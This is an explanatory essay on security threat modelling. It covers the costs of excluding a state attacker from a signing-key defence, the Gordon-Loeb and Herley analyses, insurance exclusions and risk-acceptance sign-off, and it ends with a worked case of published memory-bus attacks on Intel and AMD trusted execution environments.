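Suppose the company could move its key to a guarded room of its own, with tamper-resistant signing devices and two people present whenever anyone opens the equipment. This would cost $600,000 a year and stop 80% of the thefts that the agency would otherwise carry out. The company puts the yearly chance of such a theft at 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and its own loss at $4 million for replacing the key, investigating, and losing some sales. All these figures are invented. The yearly saving is the chance of a theft, times the loss, times the share of thefts that the defence stops:

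0.0005 × $4,000,000 × 0.8 = $1,600.

The company would pay $600,000 to save $1,600. The break-even chance is the yearly chance of theft at which the defence would just pay for itself. It equals the cost divided by the loss and by the share stopped, which here is 18.75%, or nearly one theft every five years.

But the agency wants the key so it can attack the company's customers. If malicious updates shut down hospitals and factories, the losses might total $2 billion.

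| | Company's losses only | Customers' losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $4 million | $2 billion |
| Saved each year | $1,600 | $800,000 |
| Cost each year | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Net result | $598,400 lost | $200,000 gained |
| Break-even yearly chance | 18.75% | 0.0375% |

The agency, server, guarded room and estimated chance of theft are the same in both columns. The decision depends entirely on whose losses count, and an engineer working on the server has no special authority to settle that.

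Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Contracts or courts can make a company bear some of that cost, but only as much as it can pay, because a company that can't pay $2 billion will go bankrupt instead. Counting only the company's own losses therefore understates the harm of leaving a threat out, and a small company with very large customers can always show on that basis that protecting them isn't worth the expense.

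The customers might pay for the defence themselves. If there are a thousand of them, the guarded room costs each one $600 a year and saves each about $800 on average. Some would still refuse, and a defence ministry would probably value the protection more than a bakery would. The company can't find out who would pay unless it tells customers that it has left the threat out.

### The 37% rule

Economists have also tried to work out how much protection is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built an influential model. In it, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. If the firm spends *z* dollars, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm's net benefit is

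[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of *S* in which each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The best amount to spend never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and was often lower. In one example from the first family, with an expected loss of $400,000, the best amount is $100,000, or 25%.

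In the second family, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001, spending $100,000 cuts a 50% chance of success to 25% but cuts a 99% chance only to about 98%. A firm may therefore do best to spend nothing on protecting information that is almost certain to be breached. With *L* at $400,000, this is the case once the chance of success exceeds about 70%. This result is close to Mickens's advice about the Mossad, but it follows from an assumption that spending does little to protect very exposed information. In the first family, the best amount to spend keeps rising with vulnerability.

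The 37% rule would rule out the guarded room for the signing key, whether or not customers' losses are counted. On the company's losses alone, the expected loss is $2,000 a year and the spending limit is about $740. With customers' losses included, the expected loss is $1 million and the limit is about $368,000. The room is still over that limit, although the table shows it saving $200,000 more than it costs.

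The conflict arises because Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can buy protection in any amount, with no fixed cost, whereas half of a guarded room is of no use. They note that fixed costs would raise the justified share, and other work on the model shows that relaxing one of its conditions can raise the share to 100%. The model also assumes a single threat and a firm that cares only about average results, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. A theft that could bankrupt the company and shut down hospitals is therefore outside the model, and the 37% figure is a poor reason for not defending against it.

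### Claims that no evidence can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, showed that no observation can refute the claim that a security measure is necessary. A supporter of the guarded room might make this claim instead of doing the sums above, arguing that the key isn't secure without the room. Refuting it would require finding a key that is secure without a guarded room, but nobody can observe that a key is secure, since one that has survived for years may still be stolen tomorrow. The claim that a guarded room is *enough* can be tested, because a single theft from such a room refutes it.

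A new attack can therefore justify adding a defence, but no period without attacks can justify removing one, which Herley describes as a ratchet. The resulting demands can become absurd. Someone who follows the usual advice to have a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. Adding "against a sufficiently motivated attacker" makes a claim even harder to refute, since anyone defending the claim can always reply that the attackers so far weren't motivated enough.

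Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. For example, the supporter could predict that a hired team, given a day alone with the equipment, will copy the key from the current server but not from the new devices. The company could then run that test, which might prove the supporter wrong.

Those who favour the exclusion also have a similar problem. If the true chance of theft were 1% a year, twenty times the company's estimate, the company would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without a theft, so it would learn very little from ten such years. Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but the company may never find out that an agency has copied a key, because the original stays in place.

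### How far to trust a very small number

Since experience can't supply the 0.05%, the figure has to come from an argument. Perhaps the company reasons that few agencies would want its key and that those few have easier targets. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an estimate of this kind holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, then

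*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

The first term is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the same calculation for a flawed argument. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

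Mistakes are common enough to matter when deciding whether to leave a threat out. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Many companies keep their risk estimates in spreadsheets, and audits cited in the same paper found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets.

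Suppose the software company gives its argument a 5% chance of being wrong, and puts the yearly chance of theft at 1% if it is. The combined chance is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.0975%, nearly double the first estimate. If the company counts only its own losses, the saving rises to just $3,120, which doesn't change the decision. The first estimate would have to be 375 times too low before the guarded room paid for itself. If the company includes customers' losses, the saving rises to $1.56 million and the case for the room becomes much stronger.

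Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an extremely small estimate nearly always raises it, since almost any other figure would be higher. That is less certain for 0.05%, which could easily be too high as well. If the true chance were 0.03%, the room would cost more than it saved, even with every customer counted. A second estimate would help if it came from someone who used a different method and hadn't seen the first, because two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed.

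If small chances of huge losses can justify spending, someone could demand almost any defence by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in relation to public risks. It also notes that the probabilities in cost-benefit analysis are often imprecise and contested, but people have to work with them anyway when doing nothing is itself a choice. The break-even figure gives the company some protection against such demands. Without settling on an exact probability, the company can judge whether the yearly chance of theft is plausibly above 0.0375%, or about one in 2,700, and a more expensive defence would raise that threshold.

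### Why insurance may not fill the gap

A company that rejects the guarded room may want to insure against the risk instead, but insurance works least well for state attackers. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance after the NotPetya attack of June 2017. The malware first spread through hijacked updates to Ukrainian tax software, much as an attack with a stolen signing key might, and then damaged companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey trial court sided with Merck, an appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

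Insurers were meanwhile tightening their wording. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the Merck ruling as background to a rule from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where groups called syndicates write policies. From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's required its syndicates to add exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks to new and renewed standalone cyber policies. Lloyd's was worried that a state might try to disrupt a whole country, causing many claims at once.

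Lloyd's rule on state cyber attacks is narrower than a ban on insuring against them, although people often summarise it that way. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), an update from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, sorts the clauses in use into seven types, four of which remain generally available.

| Clause | What the policy excludes |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | Every state-backed cyberattack, in war or peace |
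| Type 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war, and losses from other state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state |
| Type 3 | As Type 2, but the policy still covers peacetime losses outside the impaired state |
| Type 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but the test of impairment is whether a state responds with force and infrastructure suffers broadly |

Under Type 1, the software company would get nothing after a proven theft by a state agency. Under the other types, it might well be paid if the agency used the key quietly in peacetime against a few customers. Payment would be more doubtful if the agency used the key to shut down a country's hospitals and power stations. Losses would be most likely to reach $2 billion in that case, so the policy could fail to cover the company's largest losses.

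Someone also has to establish who carried out the attack. King & Wood Mallesons, in *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*, warns that attribution is technically and legally difficult, and notes that the insurer bears the burden of proof if no government has named the attacker. This helps the policyholder in court, but a company that has just lost its signing key may not survive a dispute that lasts as long as Merck's did.

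Many versions of the exclusion are now in use, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some syndicates thought the original rule uncompetitive because insurers elsewhere didn't have to follow it, so the company may find broader cover outside Lloyd's. It would still have to check how much a policy pays. Its present one pays up to $5 million, which is more than its own estimated loss but only 0.25% of the $2 billion, and its customers would bear most of the rest.

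## Writing the exclusion and getting it signed

Suppose the software company has decided, for now, to leave the state agency with physical access out of scope. Somebody has to write this down so that an engineer or auditor who missed the discussion can apply it. Bassill, whose home-built tablet came up earlier, thinks almost all threat models are bad because people write them by filling in forms. The form has boxes for asset, threat, likelihood, impact and treatment, and the answers only restate the headings. Bassill recommends writing in sentences and giving a reason for each thing left undefended. But a form helps the writer notice what is missing, so the entry below has twelve fixed parts, most of them written in sentences.

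### The company's entry

The names, dates and figures are invented, and the figures match those in the earlier calculations.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Anyone whose attack would score 25 points or more on the Common Criteria scale. Today we expect this to mean a state intelligence agency, or criminals who hire the same specialists. |
| Means | Reading the key from the running server's memory, defeating the disk encryption, or swapping in altered parts. |
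| Access | Opening or replacing the server or attaching equipment to it, in person or through somebody else, such as a bribed technician. Tampering before delivery counts. Remote attacks stay in scope, whoever carries them out. |
| Asset | The signing key on the server in the rented data centre. This entry does not cover backups of the key or developers' laptops. |
| Consequence | The attacker could sign malicious updates that customers' computers would install. We estimate our own loss at $4 million, and the total at up to $2 billion with customers included. |
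| Reason | A guarded room would cost $600,000 a year. We put the yearly chance of such a theft at one in 2,000, so the room would save us $1,600 a year, or $800,000 if we count our customers' losses. We can't pay for it this year. We will ask our largest customers to share the cost. |
| Protections that still apply | The locked cabinet, the operator's access list, the encrypted disk, and a specialist firm on call to help us replace the key within a day. Nobody may remove these because of this entry. |
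| Risk owner | Helen Marsh, chief technology officer, accepts this risk. The board confirmed on 24 November 2026 that the company would tolerate the loss until the expiry date. |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027. If nobody has renewed the entry by then, the board decides whether the server may go on signing updates. |
| Reopening conditions | Somebody publishes a method or sells a kit that brings the attack below 25 points. We change data centre or operator. We take on a customer whose losses would push the total well above $2 billion. A government warns that agencies are stealing signing keys. |
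| If we see the attack | Don't wait to identify the attacker. Stop signing, withdraw the key, call the specialist firm, keep the server and the door records as evidence, and tell our customers and the national cybersecurity agency. |

The first three rows replace the original exclusion, "a state agency with physical access", with a limit on effort, for the reasons given earlier. They also avoid the word "insider" because security people use it in conflicting ways.

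The reason is the most uncomfortable part to read because it shows that the guarded room would be worth its price if the company counted its customers' losses, and that the company is going without it anyway. A writer who wanted a quick signature would leave out the $800,000, and Marsh would then think she was turning down a saving of $1,600. If she and the board see both figures, they may still accept the risk for a year, but they will know they are risking their customers' money.

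The first reopening condition is there so that somebody finds out quickly when an attack drops below 25 points and decides what to do. The attack would come back into scope automatically, but the server would be no stronger than before, so the company would be promising to stop an attack that it can't stop.

### Three disputes over a one-line version

Many plans would replace all this with "Physical attacks are out of scope," a sentence that is easy to agree to but leads to arguments later.

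A researcher reports that the server will start up from any USB stick, so someone alone with it for ten minutes could install software that copies the key the next time the company signs an update. An engineer closes the report because the attack is physical. The researcher objects that any technician could do it on a routine visit. The sentence supports both readings. Under the full entry, they could score the attack. It gets 1 point for taking up to a week's work, 6 for needing an expert, 1 for needing brief access to one machine, and 0 each for using public information and ordinary equipment. The total of 8 is far below the limit, so the company has to fix the problem.

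A few months later, a burglar steals a backup of the key from the company's office. A customer asks for compensation, and the company's lawyer replies that the plan excluded physical attacks. The customer says the exclusion was about spies in a data centre. The lawyer has a case under the one-line version, because it doesn't name an asset or a place. In the full entry, the exclusion covers only the server.

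A finance manager might propose moving the server from its locked cabinet to a cheaper open rack, arguing that the company has no reason to pay for a lock if it doesn't defend against physical attacks. The security staff know that the lock is there to stop burglars, but the plan's wording supports the manager's argument. This misreading may do the most harm, because it weakens the defence against attackers the company always meant to stop. The list of protections that still apply is meant to prevent it.

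### What the standards require

Five published documents bear on who should approve such an entry. Two are from NIST, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) and *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39). The third is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international standard usually called ISO/IEC 27001. The fourth is the general model in Common Criteria (2022), which covers products that a manufacturer submits for certification. The fifth is Rescorla and Korver's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552, 2003). An RFC, or Request for Comments, is one of the documents in which engineers publish the internet's protocols.

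| Document | Who approves | What the approval means |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, SP 800-37 | The authorizing official, a senior official or executive | This person answers for running the system at its present level of risk |
| NIST, SP 800-39 | Senior leaders, who set the organisation's risk tolerance | The authorizing official may accept risks up to this level |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The risk owner | The owner approves the plan for treating the risk and accepts what remains |
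| Common Criteria | Nobody signs an acceptance; the manufacturer lists its assumptions | The buyer has to make the assumptions true |
| Rescorla and Korver, RFC 3552 | Nobody signs an acceptance; the authors list the excluded attacks | Whoever runs or uses the protocol bears the remaining risk |

SP 800-37 is the strictest about who may sign. NIST's *authorizing official* has the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. A representative may analyse the risk, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept it. Before deciding, the official consults whoever oversees risk across the organisation. The system's owner then receives the decision and must acknowledge its terms and conditions. Accepted weaknesses stay in the assessment reports, and staff watch for changes in threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact.

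NIST wrote these rules for federal agencies, so the software company can choose whether to follow them. Under the rules, the official's signature covers the whole system, including an exclusion on page 40 that the official may never have read. The company would do better to put the exclusion on its own page and have Marsh sign that.

Under SP 800-39, an official can sign only for risk that falls within the organisation's tolerance, whatever the official would personally tolerate. NIST suggests that leaders express this tolerance as zones on a chart of likelihood and impact, or through a set of representative scenarios. Scenarios would suit the company better, since its board can picture a stolen signing key more easily than a point on a chart. NIST adds that no single level of tolerance is correct and that the leaders' own attitudes strongly influence it. The board's confirmation in the entry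 therefore shows only who made the decision, which may still be unwise.

NIST's example of a sensible acceptance is a data centre in the northeastern United States whose owner does nothing about earthquakes, because major ones are rare there and protection would cost too much. An attack on the signing key is also rare and expensive to defend against, but it is harder to predict, because earthquakes have a historical record and attackers can pick the weakest target. In the same guide, NIST warns that the past behaviour of advanced persistent threats may not predict what they do next. NIST also lets organisations accept larger risks for a compelling need, such as a federal agency sharing very sensitive information with emergency workers to stop a terrorist attack. A tight budget is a much weaker reason, so the company's entry lasts only a year.

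Under SP 800-39, organisations that describe hostile attacks should also state explicitly which types of threat source their safeguards address and which they don't. ISO/IEC 27001 has no instruction this clear. It requires a "Statement of Applicability", in which the organisation lists its security controls and justifies leaving out any from the standard's own list. The company could truthfully list its locked cabinet there and never mention the agency that the cabinet won't stop. The agency would come up only if somebody had identified it as a risk. The company would then have to name a risk owner and obtain that person's acceptance, and it couldn't skip this step and still claim to conform to the standard.

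Common Criteria deals with physical security mostly through assumptions. A manufacturer writes a security target, which sets out the threats that the product and its surroundings should counter and the assumptions the product relies on. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true. Common Criteria states that "they are not tested in any way", although an evaluator can object to one that is unrealistic for that type of product. One sample assumption is that the customer will let only administrators and the maintenance staff they accompany near the product. Suppose the company puts a hardware security module certified under that assumption in the rented cabinet. If the operator's technicians work there alone at night, the certificate is still genuine, but the company isn't meeting the assumption behind it. Common Criteria calls customers "risk owners" because they are responsible for checking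 such things.

RFC 3552 has the plainest rule. Authors must describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)" and which attacks the protocol does and doesn't resist. They must consider at least six attacks on messages, including eavesdropping and replay, and identify potential denial-of-service attacks. They can't simply assume that a firewall will protect the protocol. They should also describe the residual risk to the protocol's users and operators.

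Rescorla and Korver note that protocol designers generally don't worry about physical attacks on the computers at either end. They make an exception for systems whose compromise could spread widely, such as a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites. The company's signing server is similar, because one stolen key endangers every customer. The company can't justify its exclusion by pointing out that most software projects ignore physical attacks, since most projects don't have such a server.

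### How much to publish

Organisations differ over how much of an exclusion to publish. RFCs are public, so anyone can read which attacks a protocol doesn't resist. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, is more cautious. Under its *Threat Modeling HowTo*, staff give each threat its own record, with an assigned person and a due date, and should consider making the record public unless it describes a risk in the current product. An exclusion always describes such a risk, so GitLab's record of it would stay private.

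GitLab's rule makes sense for faults that somebody is about to fix, because the secrecy ends when the fix comes out. But an exclusion may last for years, and customers who don't know about it can't protect themselves in the meantime. Email has a similar long-running debate about whether a mail server should announce its software and version. Rescorla and Korver reproduce a passage that reports the argument that securing the server is far better than hoping to hide its weaknesses. The passage strongly encourages software makers to provide a way to announce the information. The argument is weaker for an exclusion, because the company has decided not to defend against the excluded attacker and concealment might be the only protection left.

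The Common Criteria points table gives a rough idea of how much concealment helps. An attack scores 7 more points if it depends on details that the company confines to particular teams. An attack that scores 28 while the details are secret would score 21 after the company published them, which is below the 25-point limit and would bring the attack back into scope. The company could therefore undo its own exclusion by publishing too much detail, but not by publishing a general statement.

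Customers need to know who could get the key, what could happen to them, and when the company will look at the question again. The company could publish this:

> We do not protect our signing key against an attacker with the resources of a state intelligence agency who can open or replace our signing server or attach equipment to it. Such an attacker could sign updates that your computers would trust. We will review this decision by 30 November 2027. If you need stronger protection, you can test each update on an isolated machine before installing it, or talk to us.

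A few large customers may want the figures as well, and the company can share them under a non-disclosure agreement. It needs those customers to see the figures anyway if it wants them to help pay for the guarded room. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves this kind of choice to the organisation, which has to decide what to communicate, when, how and to whom, and to protect the confidentiality of its records where necessary. (A version for automated agents raises other problems, which have their own section.)

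### One list or several

A separate list of exclusions for each system would suit the company better than a single list for the whole business. "An agency can open the machine" may be a fair exclusion for the signing server but a bad one for a laptop that an employee takes abroad. If one list covers everything, an engineer working on the laptop may apply that exclusion there. Common Criteria likewise recommends that, where a product is spread over several places, threats and assumptions be discussed separately for each distinct part of its environment.

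When teams keep separate lists, the company can't easily see everything it has excluded. Five teams might each exclude the same agency for sensible local reasons, and nobody would notice that the company had stopped defending against it. This is why NIST gives someone the job of looking at risks across the whole organisation. The company can write each entry beside the system it concerns and keep one index of every entry's title, owner and expiry date. The index may be long. Bassill found that the list of things the tablet didn't protect against was longer than the list of things it did, and thought it should be.

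### An expiry date or a triggering event

Organisations also differ over when an acceptance should end. Queens College's *QC Risk Acceptance Form* (2023) limits an acceptance to one year from the date the chief information security officer approves it. GitLab has its staff revisit a threat model when the feature changes or starts being used in a different setting. ISO/IEC 27001 combines the two approaches, requiring new risk assessments at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur.

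Under SP 800-37, an authorization normally has a termination date. The organisation may drop the date if its monitoring is good enough to keep the official continuously informed, but the official must then review the risk at a set frequency. NIST doesn't let anyone rely on events alone, which is clearly right for this exclusion. The most important event, a new way of reading keys from memory, might be developed in secret or published in a conference paper that nobody at the company reads. A set date prompts a review even if nobody has noticed the event. But with only a date, the company would wait until November to decide about a kit that went on sale in January. Its entry therefore lists both a review date and the events that trigger an earlier review. It also states what happens if the date passes and nobody acts, which many forms leave out.

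### How acceptances go wrong

A common mistake is to have the exclusion signed by someone who won't bear the loss. Security managers often sign because they understand the threat best, but they may control neither the budget for a defence nor the business that would suffer without one. Tenable's *Security Authorization*, which reprints an older NIST rule, describes authorizing officials as people who oversee the budget for a system or answer for the work that depends on it. On the Louisiana Division of Administration's *Risk Acceptance Form*, the chief information security officer and the chief information officer sign instead, and the agency's managers then state whether they agree with the risk and the recommendation, explain any disagreement, and propose alternatives.

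Conflicts of interest can also start before anybody signs. Under Washington State University's *Control Exception Procedure* (2026), the owner of a system requests the exception and fills in the risk analysis. This is practical because the owner knows the system, but the owner may also want the request to succeed, so somebody else should check the analysis. NIST's framework separates the roles at the signing stage. An authorizing official can't also be the owner of the system, according to revolveruk30's online notes, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems*.

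More signatures don't necessarily help. The Queens College form has room for seven approvers, from the system's owner up to the college president, and each may assume that another has read it carefully. At the software company, no signature can fully solve the problem, because most of the loss would fall on customers, who don't work there. Marsh can take responsibility for the decision but can't pay $2 billion. The best available remedy is to tell the customers, and to consult the largest ones before the entry takes effect.

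Acceptance can also become a habit. In an article published by ISC2 (2025), an association of security professionals, a practitioner warns that exceptions slowly become the rule and staff learn that any risk can be "signed away". This is one person's experience, but it is plausible, since a signer who argued for a month over the first acceptance may only change the date on the fifth renewal. Queens College makes this harder by requiring the applicant to justify the acceptance and describe in detail a compensating control, which is another protection that partly makes up for the missing one. The company could also require each renewal to include a new risk estimate from someone who hasn't seen the old one.

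Sometimes a company adds an exclusion only after something has gone wrong. It might receive the report about the USB stick, add "attacks that start the server from external media" to its exclusions, and close the report the same afternoon. Adding an exclusion after a report can be honest, since the report may reveal an attack that nobody had thought of and that the company can't afford to stop. But the company should judge the report by the text in force when it arrived, and the new exclusion needs its own reason and signature. Dated versions show which text was in force. ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to control changes to their documents, and its list of controls includes protecting records from falsification. Under a similar NIST rule for assessments, assessors add their new findings after a repair but leave the original results unchanged.

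The last failure usually starts outside the security team. A salesperson who has never seen the plan writes on the company's website that its updates are "secure against nation-state attackers". That may be true of some remote attacks, but the plan contradicts it for the signing server. A defence ministry that reads only the website may skip the isolated machine and install every update immediately. The same promise can end up in contracts, where it is harder to withdraw. Marsh should check the company's public claims and standard contracts against the entry before she signs it, and the marketing staff should have a copy of the published version. If the company doesn't want customers to read the exclusion next to the advertisement, it should change the advertisement or pay for the guarded room.

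## Worked case: physical attacks on processors that protect data in use

Anyone who buys or rents computers depends on their suppliers' exclusions as well as their own. Some processors now encrypt a customer's data in memory even while a program is using it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer this protection to customers who don't want to trust their cloud provider, but Intel and AMD exclude certain attacks by people who can open the server. In 2025 researchers published three such attacks, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000.

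### What the makers promise

Encryption has long protected data on disks and in transit across networks, but a program normally needs its data unencrypted while it runs. Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a server with other customers' machines. The provider runs these machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can read and change anything in an ordinary virtual machine's memory. Providers vet their staff and audit access, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that these are administrative controls and the hypervisor can still read and change that memory.

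A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the processor shields from the other software on the computer, including the hypervisor. Intel's SGX protects an application or part of one, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, which run most large AI models. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the aim as keeping users' data from the "owner/operators of the systems". The GPU needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE, so Nvidia's customers also rely on that processor's protections.

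A TEE depends on memory encryption and attestation. In AMD's version, an engine on the processor chip encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. A small separate processor on the same chip creates a key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. This processor also handles attestation, which lets a remote customer check what software the virtual machine started with. It computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key derived from secrets AMD built into the chip. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates before sending any data. A valid signature means that a genuine AMD chip started that software, though the software may still have faults.

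In its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD (2020) excluded from its threat model a provider that refuses to run the virtual machine, along with several ways of inferring data from the processor's behaviour. AMD claimed protection against cold-boot attacks, in which an attacker analyses the memory chips offline. But it excluded attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory, while the virtual machine is running, describing them as "very complex" and needing a lot of local access and resources. According to *CCX* (2026), the processor designer Arm does consider some physical attacks on memory, such as probing, in its threat model, although the protection depends on each implementation.

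### Why repeated ciphertext gives data away

Current server TEEs from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a hospital's program writes each patient's test result to the same place in memory. The codes below are invented.

| Patient | Result the program writes | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
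|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 7F2A | 7F2A |
| 2 | Positive | C914 | 03BD |
| 3 | Negative | 7F2A | E618 |
| 4 | Negative | 7F2A | 5A90 |
| 5 | Positive | C914 | B7C2 |

Someone watching the bus sees only the codes. Without a counter, only two codes appear, so the observer can tell which patients share a result. If patient 3 mentions that her test was negative, the observer learns that 7F2A means negative and can work out everyone's result without the key. With a counter, the processor mixes in a number that changes at every write, so no code repeats and patient 3's result doesn't reveal anyone else's.

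An attacker who can also control the bus could wait for patient 5's positive result and replace it with the old 7F2A. The program would then read "negative". A freshness check would stop this replay attack, because the processor would detect that the old code no longer matches the counter.

Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way as test results. A signing program may read its secret key a few bits at a time, using each piece to choose an entry from a small table in memory. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted table can match each entry the program fetches to the recording and so learn the key. Programmers often write such code to take the same time whatever the key is, but that doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

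### What Intel gave up for more memory

SGX originally ran on personal computers and had both protections. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes the design, in which every 64-byte block of data has its own 64-bit version number, which changes the ciphertext. The chip can't hold a number for every block, so most sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could roll them back too. A tree of further counters protects those numbers, and its top level stays on the chip.

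Each level added to the tree multiplied the memory it could protect by eight, but the processor had to fetch more data to check that memory. TEE.fail reports that encrypted memory grew from 512 megabytes in SGX on personal computers to 1 terabyte in SGX on servers. That is roughly 2,000 times as much, which would have required four more levels.

Intel's engineers explained their choice in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in March 2021. They described removing the tree and adding other checks so that malicious software still couldn't alter or replay protected memory, and they compared the two designs.

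| Attack on memory | Earlier SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, altering or replaying it with software | Protected | Protected |
| Reading it with hardware | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
| Altering or replaying it with hardware | Protected | Not protected |

A note to the comparison gives the limit on reading. An attacker with a device on a running server's bus sees the ciphertext many times, so Intel had acknowledged the essential weakness four years before the attacks, and customers who read the note could have known about it.

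The trade was defensible in 2021, when customers wanted to put whole applications inside SGX and the old design would have slowed those applications down. It may not be permanent. The replay-resistant design in *Secure Scattered Memory* ran only 10% slower than Intel's kind of encryption in that paper's experiments. But a fix has to be in the processor's hardware, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for one unrealistic as of 2026.

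### The three attacks

All three attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers attacked | DDR4, with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4, with Intel SGX | DDR5, with Intel SGX and TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
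| What the device does | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to protected memory | SGX attestation keys | Intel certification keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD |

A team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The same team published the BadRAM attack in 2024, after which processor makers added checks for false memory addresses when a server starts up. The new device behaves normally during those checks and redirects addresses later, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). According to KU Leuven's announcement, the attack needs limited physical access to the motherboard.

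WireTap, a passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the keys a processor uses to prove that it is running SGX. A thief could use these keys to pose as genuine SGX hardware, the researchers explained in another report in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker in both studies has full access to the server's hardware and software, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. The server's owner already has both kinds of access, which a burglar would struggle to get.

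The WireTap researchers and a colleague then extended the method to newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. The researchers' setup used second-hand equipment and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. They think a computer hobbyist could manage it. The attacker must also modify the server's operating system.

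On the Intel machines, the researchers extracted the provisioning certification key, which vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports. The server had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, so installing every available fix would not have helped. With that key, the researchers could sign false reports for programs running on any processor, outside a trusted execution environment. A customer checking the signature would find a valid chain of certificates leading back to Intel.

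Chuang and colleagues tried this against services that people use. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, could see its secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. They also ran a language model chat service outside any TEE while it passed both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. To pass Nvidia's, they presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts private. They took one node's own key from memory and used it to get the network's master key, so they didn't need attestation keys.

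On AMD, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The processor supported ciphertext hiding, a newer feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing even encrypted memory, but an attacker on the memory bus doesn't need to go through the hypervisor.

### How Intel and AMD replied

Intel (2025) answered the two DDR4 attacks by citing its 2021 paper. The company wrote that the attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offered, and that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but only its newer processors have this mode, and Battering RAM targeted an older generation. Integrity mode detects altered data, so by itself it wouldn't stop an attacker who only reads memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel added that the DDR5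 attack did not change its position.

In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD replied to the Battering RAM team that it planned no mitigations because the attack lay outside the threat model it had published in 2020. A month later, it gave much the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), writing that "physical vector attacks" were out of scope.

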